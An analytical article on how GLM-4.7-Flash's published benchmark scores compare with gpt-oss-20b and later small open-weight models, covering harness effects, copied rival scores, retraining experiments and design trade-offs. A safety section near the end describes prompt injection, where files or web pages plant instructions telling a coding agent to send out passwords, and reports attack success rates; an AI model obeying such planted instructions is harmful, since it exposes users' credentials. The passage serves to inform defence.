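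LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests. The model writes a complete program, which has to pass hidden tests. Each problem has a date, so testers can choose ones that appeared after a model's training data ends. Z.ai gives the benchmark version, v6, but not the dates of the problems it used. A user on Flash's discussion page, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, has asked for the best settings for this test.

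In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a software project and a bug report, and has to change the code to fix the bug. A task counts as solved if the tests for that bug now pass and the project's other tests still do. OpenAI had people check the tasks and kept 500. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), this addressed vague bug reports, overly specific tests and correct solutions that the original benchmark marked wrong. The bugs and their fixes are public, so any of the three models may have been trained on some of them.

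In τ²-Bench, the model acts as a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the company's rules, which might forbid a refund on a cheap ticket. The score depends mainly on whether the company's records are correct at the end. In the phone company tasks, the customer also has to act, for example by switching on mobile data when the agent asks.

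BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. A typical question might ask for a novelist who fits five unrelated conditions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, even though they had to work for at least two hours before giving up on one.

### How much could be luck

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is:

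standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error at the usual 95% level is about twice that. For Flash's AIME score:

√(0.916 × 0.084 / 30) = 0.051, so the margin is about ±10 points

A gap of 0.1 points is therefore not meaningful. Flash could not have scored 91.6% in one run, since 27 correct answers out of 30 give 90.0% and 28 give 93.3%. Z.ai must have averaged several runs but doesn't say how many. Averaging reduces the random variation from token sampling, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

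For Flash's SWE-bench score, with 500 tasks:

√(0.592 × 0.408 / 500) = 0.022, so the margin is about ±4.3 points

The difference between two models' scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone, about ±6 points, because both scores are uncertain. The 25-point gap between 59.2% and 34.0% is too large to be due to chance, but the 1.5-point gap between 59.2% and 60.7% could easily be.

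By the same formula, Flash's 3.7-point lead on GPQA could also be luck, but its 3.5-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam probably isn't, because that test has many more questions.

### What Z.ai disclosed

Z.ai published the sampling settings for its tests. The last column is the largest number of tokens the model can write in one reply.

| Tests | Temperature | Top-p | Longest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
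| Most tests | 1.0 | 0.95 | 131,072 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.7 | 1.0 | 16,384 |
| τ²-Bench | 0 | not given | 16,384 |

The same text appears on the card for the large model, GLM-4.7. It includes settings for Terminal Bench 2, for which Flash's card gives no score.

Z.ai doesn't name the harness for any of the agent tests. It also doesn't say whether it ran the other two models itself or took their scores from elsewhere.

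Z.ai probably took most of the rival models' scores from Nvidia. A month before Flash came out, Nvidia compared its own 30-billion-parameter model with the same two rivals in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). For five of Z.ai's seven tests, all ten rival scores are the same in both tables. Some of these scores may match only because Nvidia used the developers' own published results where it could, and Z.ai could have done the same. But the SWE-bench scores of 22.0 and 34.0 have an asterisk in Nvidia's table, which seems to mark results that Nvidia measured itself.

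The τ²-Bench scores offer another clue:

| | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's report | 49.0 | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| Z.ai's table | not included | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Z.ai's two numbers are the same as Nvidia's first two, but shifted one column to the right. This may be a copying error, since two independent runs would be unlikely to produce the same pair of numbers. If so, it's harmless, because it changes the rivals' scores by at most 1.3 points.

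### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 37.4% on SWE-bench Verified at low reasoning effort, 53.2% at medium and 60.7% at high. At higher effort, the model writes more reasoning before it acts.

A reader on Hacker News noticed the conflict between 34 and 60.7 on the day Flash came out. It is more striking because Z.ai's scores for gpt-oss-20b on AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam exactly match OpenAI's high-effort results without tools, which are in the same column of OpenAI's table as the 60.7%. Nvidia's report should have used the 60.7% too, since Nvidia's stated rule is to prefer official scores. Nvidia probably made an exception so that all three models in its table would run in the same open-source harness, OpenHands.

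Several differences between the two tests could have lowered the score.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with particular tools and its own message format, Harmony. Most harnesses offer different tools and send messages in a more common format, which the inference engine must convert. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examines the logs of the larger gpt-oss-120b from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where it scored 26%, and reports that the model called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the harness had no such tool.

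Mavrin then gave gpt-oss-20b tasks without any tool definitions and recorded its attempted calls to find out which tools it calls by default. When Mavrin put tool definitions in the developer message, as OpenAI's documentation advises, the model didn't call the tools reliably. With the definitions in the system message, it used the directory-listing tool in 98.6% of suitable tests, compared with 29.4% without definitions.

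With these tools and the original message format, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of all 500 tasks at high effort and 53.3% at medium, almost exactly matching OpenAI's results. This is good evidence that OpenAI's 60.7% is genuine. However, Mavrin made both changes together, so it is unclear which mattered more. At high effort the model often ran out of context, and Mavrin restarted those attempts until they reached an answer. Counting them as failures would give a lower score.

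*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a later report from Nvidia, shows how much the harness alone can change a model's score. Nvidia's model solved 60.5% of the tasks in OpenHands, 59.2% in OpenCode and 53.7% in Codex. The report lists 41.9% for gpt-oss-120b in OpenHands, while OpenAI reported 62.4%.

Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Nano doesn't give the reasoning level for its SWE-bench run of gpt-oss-20b. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b scores 37.4% even in OpenAI's own setup, close enough to 34.0% that the difference could be chance. The model defaults to medium, so a tester who didn't set a level would have scored about 7.5 points lower than at high effort.

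**Token limits.** Z.ai's limit for a reply in SWE-bench is 16,384 tokens. On AIME problems, gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average, but reasoning before a single tool call is usually much shorter, so the limit would cut off only some replies. The size of the context window also matters. When OpenAI (2025) announced its closed models o3 and o4-mini, it reported that a window of 256,000 tokens, twice the size of gpt-oss-20b's, raised o4-mini's score by about 3%.

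OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks because the other 23 didn't work on its systems. The model solved about 290 of the 477, or 60.7%. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 57.9%, so leaving them out raised the score by at most 2.8 points.

| Possible cause | Likely effect on gpt-oss-20b's score |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable harness | about 20 points, if the loss is as large as for gpt-oss-120b |
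| Medium instead of high effort | 7.5 points |
| Low instead of high effort | 23.3 points |
| Shorter context or replies | probably a few points |
| 500 tasks instead of 477 | at most 2.8 points |

Medium effort and the harness loss seen with gpt-oss-120b would together lower gpt-oss-20b's score from 60.7% to about 33%, very close to the disputed 34.0%. That may be a coincidence, since the two effects may not simply add and the gpt-oss-120b score may itself include a lower effort level. But it shows that 34.0% is a believable result for gpt-oss-20b under poor conditions.

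Both scores can therefore be correct. Someone might get roughly 34.0% by connecting gpt-oss-20b to an ordinary coding harness without much care, while 60.7% is what it can score with the tools it was trained to use. Flash's 59.2% comes from Z.ai, which had every reason to choose a suitable harness. Comparing that with 34.0% sets Flash at its best against gpt-oss-20b in a harness that didn't suit it. If the table used each developer's own score, the two models would be roughly level on SWE-bench, and Flash would lead on five tests instead of six.

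### The altered τ²-Bench

Z.ai changed τ²-Bench before running it. In the retail and telecom domains, it added a prompt for the simulated customers because they sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. In the airline domain, it used corrections that Anthropic had proposed in its report on Claude Opus 4.5.

Such changes make sense, because if the simulated customer hangs up too early, the agent fails through no fault of its own. OpenAI had seen the simulated customer make mistakes in the shop tasks of the older τ-Bench, and replaced the model playing it with one that followed instructions better. Z.ai's version is probably a more accurate test of an agent than the original.

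Z.ai's changes make this a different and easier test because they remove some of the failures. If the rivals' scores came from Nvidia's report, they were measured without those changes. Z.ai doesn't say which model played the customer or how many times it ran each task. For comparison, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) names the customer model and averages eight trials. A user on Flash's discussion page has asked Z.ai to publish its code for the test.

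Nvidia's 47.5% score for gpt-oss-20b also seems to combine results from two versions of the benchmark. It is the average of 38.0% for the airline tasks, 54.8% for the shop tasks and 49.7% for the phone company tasks. The first two scores are identical to OpenAI's high-effort results on the older τ-Bench, which had no phone company tasks. Nvidia's model page for Nemotron 3 Nano lists 38.0% for the shop tasks as well and an average of 48.7%, which is not the average of the three scores beside it.

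The airline corrections alone couldn't explain all of Flash's lead of more than 30 points. Even with a perfect airline score, gpt-oss-20b would average 68.2%, below Flash's 79.5%. The effect of the added customer prompt is unknown because Z.ai doesn't report a score without it. Flash may well be better at this kind of work, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

### Unclear BrowseComp scores

A long web search can fill the context window, so some harnesses delete old material along the way. In *Jais 3* (2026), for example, the harness removes all earlier tool calls and results when the context reaches 95,000 tokens, and the model then continues. According to the report, its BrowseComp scores aren't strictly comparable because the harness differs between models.

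This kind of context management raises the large GLM-4.7's BrowseComp score from 52.0% to 67.5%, according to Z.ai's card for that model. Flash's card lists only one score, 42.8%, and doesn't say whether Z.ai used context management. If it did, and Flash gained as many points as GLM-4.7, Flash would score about 27% without it, no better than the 28.3% that Z.ai lists for gpt-oss-20b.

The source of the 28.3% is unclear. Neither OpenAI's nor Nvidia's table of results for gpt-oss-20b includes BrowseComp. *AgentFold* (2025) lists 28.3% as the score of OpenAI's o4-mini. Z.ai may have copied the number from the wrong row of a table, or the two models may happen to have the same score.

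The Qwen model's score of 2.29% is probably due more to a lack of training for web search than to its size. AgentFold, a web agent trained from another 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to condense its own history, reached 36.2%.

### What counts as the same class

Z.ai's claim is about the 30B class, which gpt-oss-20b fits only loosely by total parameters, though it matches Flash in active ones.

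By file size, the versions that the companies published aren't close. OpenAI's download is about 14 GB and Flash's is 62 GB, so the gpt-oss model closest to Flash is the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. The Hacker News reader who noticed the conflicting SWE-bench scores made this point too. These are the developers' own results for the four tests that both companies reported:

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
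|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 31.2 billion | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Published file | 62 GB | 14 GB | 65 GB |
| AIME 25 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| GPQA | 75.2 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.2 | 60.7 | 62.4 |

The larger OpenAI model scores higher than Flash on all four benchmarks, though only its GPQA lead is more than a few points. It would be the natural alternative to uncompressed Flash for a company with a large server.

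For home users, the choice is between Flash and gpt-oss-20b, as in Z.ai's table, because a 4-bit copy of Flash fits on a 24 GB graphics card and gpt-oss-120b doesn't. But while OpenAI's scores are for the 4-bit parameters that people download, Z.ai gives no scores for a compressed copy of Flash.

Z.ai also left out models that fit the class better than gpt-oss-20b, such as Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about as many total and active parameters as Flash. By Nvidia's figures, Nemotron beats Flash on LiveCodeBench, with 68.3%, and loses on the other five tests the two tables share. Its 38.8% on SWE-bench was measured with OpenHands, so the comparison with Flash's 59.2% has the same weakness as the one with gpt-oss-20b.

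Z.ai also left out Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba offers in a version with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and used the general reasoning model from the same family instead. One Hacker News commenter, who ran models of this size at home mostly to write missing tests, got better results from Qwen3-Coder than from Nemotron 3 Nano. Since Z.ai recommends GLM-4.7-Flash mainly for programming, Qwen3-Coder would have been a more demanding comparison than the general model.

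## Independent tests, further training and later rivals

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, also ranked GLM-4.7-Flash above gpt-oss-20b in the first half of 2026. But researchers who ran Flash in a plain coding harness got 33% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, well below Z.ai's 59.2%. Newer models that fit on similar home hardware have since overtaken Flash.

### The Artificial Analysis index

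Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on many models and combines the results into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Mordi reported on the site Aigazine that Flash scored 30 on version 4.0 of the index, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The larger GLM-4.7 scored 42.

The company's own post from April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), confirms the 30 and lists gpt-oss-20b, at high reasoning effort, at about 24. A post from June, Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026), gives 24.5 for the same model. These are the scores of models with about 3 to 4 billion active parameters, all from before the company changed the index in mid-June:

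| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | Alibaba | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google | 31 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Z.ai | 30 |
| Nemotron Cascade 2 30B A3B | Nvidia | 28 |
| North Mini Code | Cohere | 27.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 24.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | about 24 |

These numbers are better than Z.ai's table for comparing Flash with gpt-oss-20b, because Artificial Analysis tested both models and has no stake in either. The company says it uses the same prompts for every model, follows the developer's advice on temperature, and lets reasoning models generate as many tokens as their developers allow.

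Even under identical conditions, part of Flash's lead of five or six points over gpt-oss-20b could come from agent tests that don't offer the tools OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with. Mavrin's experiments showed how much that model depends on those tools.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Coding Index, which combines two programming tests. Flash scored 25.9 on it, while Cohere's North Mini Code, which has 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active ones, scored 33.4. Cohere's model was therefore clearly better at programming in June, despite its lower overall score.

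### What went into the 30

*Z.ai Models*, a page on the model-data site LLMBase, lists the results for seven of the tests. The programming scores agree with the company's own number, since their average is exactly 25.9 when Terminal-Bench Hard is counted twice and SciCode once. The last column shows Z.ai's result where it published one.

| Test | Task | Artificial Analysis, % | Z.ai, % |
|---|---|---|---|
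| τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a phone company's customers | 98.8 | 79.5 (three domains) |
| IFBench | Follow exact instructions | 60.8 | none |
| GPQA | Answer hard science questions | 58.1 | 75.2 |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents | 35.0 | none |
| SciCode | Write scientific programs | 33.7 | none |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete tasks on a command line | 22.0 | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer specialists' questions | 7.1 | 14.4 |

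In Artificial Analysis's tests, Flash scored much lower on the two question-answering benchmarks than Z.ai reported. The gap on GPQA is 17 points, too large to be chance on a test of 198 questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam Flash got only half the score Z.ai reported. The cause is unknown. Artificial Analysis tests models through companies that host them, so a fault in one host's setup could have lowered the scores, but Z.ai's settings may also have been unusually favourable. Either way, Flash's small reported leads over gpt-oss-20b on these two benchmarks look less certain.

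The customer service result supports Z.ai. Nvidia had measured 49.7% for gpt-oss-20b on the phone company tasks, about half of Flash's 98.8%. The two testers may have used different simulated customers, but that would hardly explain a 49-point gap, so Flash seems much better at this kind of work.

It is less clear how well that skill extends to other tasks. If Z.ai's 79.5% is a plain average of the three domains, a score near 99% on the phone company tasks would mean an average of only about 70% on the airline and shop tasks. Since the model gets a nearly perfect score on one set of agent tasks but completes only 22% of another, it was probably trained heavily on tasks like the first.

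Mordi also reported weak results on factual knowledge and a score of 0.3% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Small models are generally weak on facts. In its April post, Artificial Analysis found that even the best models with fewer than 32 billion parameters trailed far behind GPT-5 on knowledge and on avoiding invented answers, although they matched it overall. Flash will probably write more reliable code if it can look up a library's documentation instead of relying on its training.

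### Why the score later fell to 15

Artificial Analysis' later Portuguese page, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do GLM-4.7-Flash (Reasoning)*, gives Flash a score of 15 on an index that has become much harder, though the downloadable model hasn't changed. The page also labels the model obsolete and suggests GLM-5, which is far too large for a home computer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 on 16 June. It replaced τ²-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard with harder tests and dropped IFBench because the leading models' scores on it had become too similar. These changes removed the two tests in the table on which Flash had scored highest. Version 4.1.1, released on 6 August, made only small changes (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

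OpenAI's model fell too. It scored 24.5 in early June and 15 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Flash vs gpt-oss-20b*.

Artificial Analysis made a bigger change with version 5.0 of the index, which the news log on its front page dates to 27 October. The current version, 5.0.1, has no test in the same form as in version 4.1.1, though it keeps harder or revised forms of several. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August and now scores 20. North Mini Code scored 27.6 in June and has 3 on Artificial Analysis' later page, *North Mini Code*. The company had rescaled the index before. According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below.

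The scores of 30 and 24.5 are still the best comparison between Flash and gpt-oss-20b. Both models also have a score of 15, but Artificial Analysis doesn't give the index version for Flash's. If it is version 4.1.1, the two models are about level on the harder tests, but if it is version 5, the scores can't be compared. Artificial Analysis also marks Flash's 15 as an estimate, which means that it hasn't run all the current tests on the model.

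### Flash in a plain coding harness

The most detailed outside test of Flash comes from *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI agents can build AI systems without human help. Its six tasks included training a small language model from scratch and writing an inference engine. In another task, an agent had 12 hours and four Nvidia GB300 processors to make GLM-4.7-Flash a better coding agent through reinforcement learning.

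To measure improvement, the researchers first had to test Flash as Z.ai released it. They used two sets of tasks:

- 73 tasks to complete on a command line, each with a program that checks the result
- 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, sampled so that the whole evaluation would fit into four hours

The model had one attempt at each task in mini-swe-agent, a harness that offers little more than a command line. It could write up to 8,192 tokens per reply and use a context of 65,536 tokens. The time limit was 10 minutes for a command-line task and 50 minutes for a SWE-bench task.

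Flash solved 32 of the 73 command-line tasks and 33 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks. The overall score is the average of the two success rates:

(32/73 + 33/100) / 2 = (0.438 + 0.330) / 2 = 0.384

### Why 33% and 59.2% differ

The difference is too large for the smaller sample to explain. With 100 tasks the margin of error is about ±9 points, so after a result of 33% the true rate could be as high as about 42%, which is still far below Z.ai's 59.2%.

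The limit of 8,192 tokens per reply explains some of it. Z.ai allowed 16,384. In 24 of the 100 trials, Flash reached the limit at least once without calling a tool, so that reply ended before it had done anything. Flash may have solved some of those 24 tasks anyway, and it would surely have failed others even with more tokens. If it failed all 24 only because of the limit, its score without the limit would have been 57%.

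Z.ai could also give the model three times as much context and chose its own harness, which it hasn't named. A general-purpose harness may not turn on Preserved Thinking, the setting Z.ai recommends for two other agent tests.

Z.ai's 59.2% comes from a setup that it chose itself, while the 33% comes from a simple setup with tight limits. Someone who runs Flash in an ordinary harness on a home machine, where long replies are slow and memory limits the context, may well get a score closer to 33%.

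Flash's 33% is also almost the same as the 34.0% that Z.ai lists for gpt-oss-20b, which probably came from a harness that didn't suit OpenAI's model. Flash, too, can lose more than 20 points when someone other than its developer sets up the test. The similar scores don't show that the models are equal, because the harnesses and tasks were different. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-20b, so their results can't be used to compare the two under equal conditions.

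### What twelve hours of training added

This experiment was possible because Flash's weights are open, which lets people outside Z.ai retrain the model. Flash was already a common choice for such work. Z.ai used it to test sparse attention, other researchers used it to study how to prune experts, and the developers of Miles, a reinforcement learning program, had published a recipe for training it as an agent.

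That recipe was the human benchmark for the AI agents. It works much like the coding stage of GLM-4.5's training, with eight attempts at each of four tasks for every update. Miles made 108 updates in 12 hours, using 655 command-line tasks from the same collection as the 73 test tasks. None of the training tasks came from SWE-bench.

This table shows how many tasks each version of Flash solved. In the last three rows, the command-line counts (and the 35 for Opus 5) were calculated from the published averages, or the averages from the counts.

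| Who trained Flash | Command-line tasks (of 73) | SWE-bench tasks (of 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Z.ai's release) | 32 | 33 | 0.384 |
| People, with the Miles recipe | 48 | 42 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 45 | 0.533 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 43 | 0.530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50 | 35 | 0.517 |

The human recipe added 0.155 to the score. Over both sets, 37 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 12 from solved to unsolved. If training had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

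The success rate rose by 22 points on the command-line tasks, which resembled the training tasks, and by 9 points on SWE-bench. With only 100 SWE-bench tasks, a gain of 9 points could be luck, although Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 12 and 10 points with their own training programs. Opus 5 had the best command-line result but gained only 2 points on SWE-bench. Training on one kind of coding work evidently carries over only partly to another.

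The three AI agents scored slightly lower than the human recipe, but by margins that chance could easily produce. The agents had no internet access and had to write most of the training software themselves. Using GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10.86, not counting the processors.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each trained only about 1.5 billion of Flash's parameters, those in attention, the shared experts and the dense first layer. They left the router and all the routed experts unchanged. Training about 5% of the model was therefore enough to match a recipe that changed all of it. This is encouraging for people who want to adapt Flash with less hardware, because the training program stores extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts, so training fewer parameters takes less memory.

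### How training can fail

Eight other agents, all built on open-weight models, did significantly worse than the human recipe. Seven barely changed Flash's performance. Several made only one to four updates. Others lost their updates to rounding, which can happen whenever a model is trained in 16-bit numbers.

In BF16, the 16-bit format, a parameter near 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.0001. If each training step should add 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value every time and the parameter never changes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol avoided this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters they trained. Small changes add up in that copy, and only the version that generates text is rounded. Opus 5 instead made its training steps two and a half times as large.

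One agent, MiniMax M3 running in OpenAI's Codex harness, made Flash much worse by training it on records of coding sessions that left out the tools' replies, and by using very large training steps. The retrained model solved only 9 SWE-bench tasks. In 74 of 100 trials, up from 24, it kept reasoning until it hit the reply limit without calling a tool. A retrained copy of Flash from an unknown publisher could have similar faults, so it is worth testing against the original before relying on it.

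After successful training, the model solves more tasks because it keeps working longer, and each extra round adds to the wait on a home machine. Opus 5 measured an average of 29.6 rounds per task after its training, up from 19.4. On the command-line tasks, Z.ai's original never ran out of time, while most of the trained versions did so between 4 and 22 times.

### What is known about safety

Z.ai's model card for Flash has benchmark scores, sampling settings and setup commands, but no safety test results. OpenAI's card for the gpt-oss models includes some, such as how often the models comply with requests they should refuse.

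Hidden instructions are a more practical risk for a coding agent. A web page or a file in a downloaded project might contain instructions to send passwords to a stranger, and the agent might follow them. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still execute commands on the user's computer.

Meta measured this risk for its own Muse Glimmer and two other models that compete with Flash. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports results from a version of AgentDojo, which plants such instructions in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% against Qwen3.6 27B. Meta also tested whether the models reveal personal details where those details don't belong. Qwen3.6 27B did so about twice as often as Muse Glimmer and more than four times as often as Gemma.

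These results are not direct evidence about Flash, but they make it unlikely that an older model of similar size with no published defence would reliably resist such attacks. It is safer to run such an agent in a container that holds only the project and no passwords, and to require approval before it uses the network.

If 12 hours of training on a twentieth of Flash's parameters can change how the model works on code, similar training could probably weaken any refusals it learned from safety training. The same applies to every open-weight model.

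### Newer models for the same machines

Flash's lead among small open-weight models lasted less than three months. By 13 April, four newer models with no more than 35 billion parameters ranked above it on the same version of Artificial Analysis's index. Two were Qwen3.5 35B A3B and Gemma 4 26B A4B. The others were Qwen3.5 27B, which scored 42, and Gemma 4 31B, which scored 39.

The last two are dense models, so they run much slower on home hardware. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter dense model reads about 15 GB from memory for each token, while Flash reads 2 GB. On a laptop with 150 GB per second of memory bandwidth, this limits the dense model to 10 tokens per second and Flash to about 75.

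An even stronger dense model, Qwen 3.8 27B, followed in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that its score was only one point below that of GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model with 753 billion parameters. On the same version of the index, gpt-oss-20b scored 15.

Qwen3.8 27B looks less exceptional on the harder tests in version 5. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, it scores 20 on that version, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scores 32. Part of that gap comes from improvements in GLM-5.3, but small models may also do relatively better on older tests. Qwen3.8 27B is still far ahead of anything Flash's generation offered at its size.

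Meta released Muse Glimmer on 26 October for machines with 32 GB of graphics memory. It has about 30 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and uses the Apache 2.0 licence. Meta reports that it solved 76.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.2% for Qwen3.6 27B and 66.6% for Gemma 4 31B. All three scores are higher than the 59.2% Z.ai reported for Flash, but different companies ran these tests, so the exact gap is uncertain.

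Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks small models on a separate scale, the Progress Index. It uses a method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of each test together with the ability of each model, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. These are some of the leading models:

| Model | Parameters in all | Active per token | Progress Index |
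|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | all | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | 27 billion | all | 303 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36 billion | 4 billion | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer, high effort | 30 billion | all | 267 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 36 billion | 3 billion | 261 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | all | 254 |

Flash isn't on this list. For someone who chose it for its speed, the closest replacements are K2 Horizon MoVA and Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which use about as few parameters per token. The Qwen model's predecessor, Qwen3.5 35B A3B, beat Flash by seven points on the same tests in April. Each replacement has 36 billion parameters and takes about 20 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, so it fits on a 24 GB card with less room to spare than Flash.

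### Meta's case against Flash's design

Meta's team considered a mixture of experts for Muse Glimmer but decided against it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes how the team trained a series of increasingly large models in each of three designs: a dense one, one that uses an eighth of its experts for each token, and one that uses a sixteenth, as Flash does with four of its 64 routed experts. The team chose the sizes so that the final model in each design would fit into 32 GB.

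With equal memory, the dense design needed only 40% to 50% as much training computation as the mixture of experts to predict text equally well. This is plausible because a mixture of experts fills much of its memory with parameters that are idle for any one token.

The comparison leaves out how long users wait, and Flash's main advantage is its shorter wait. Meta partly closes the speed gap with speculative decoding, using a drafting component it released with its dense model. For long unattended jobs on a 32 GB graphics card, the dense model's better answers are probably worth the slower speed. Flash's design still makes sense on a laptop with slow memory.

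Meta's team also tested two versions of a simplified form of multi-head latent attention, the method that keeps Flash's KV cache small. Both did worse than grouped-query attention on long texts, as measured by RULER, so the team kept grouped-query attention. Muse Glimmer saves memory because most of its layers attend only to the last 2,048 tokens, and each layer stores only two sets of keys and values. Based on these dimensions, its cache grows by less than 18 KB per token, a third of Flash's 54 KB.

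### The next Flash

Z.ai later gave the Flash name to a much larger model. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, while the full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. In another of their tasks, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues asked agents to build an inference engine for GLM-5.3-Flash on four GB300 processors.

Even at 2.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3-Flash takes 100 GB. That is too large for any home graphics card, so it needs a machine with at least 128 GB of shared memory. Even there, each token would require reading almost five times as many parameters as with GLM-4.7-Flash. For people with a 24 GB card, the newer models that can replace GLM-4.7-Flash come from Alibaba and other companies.
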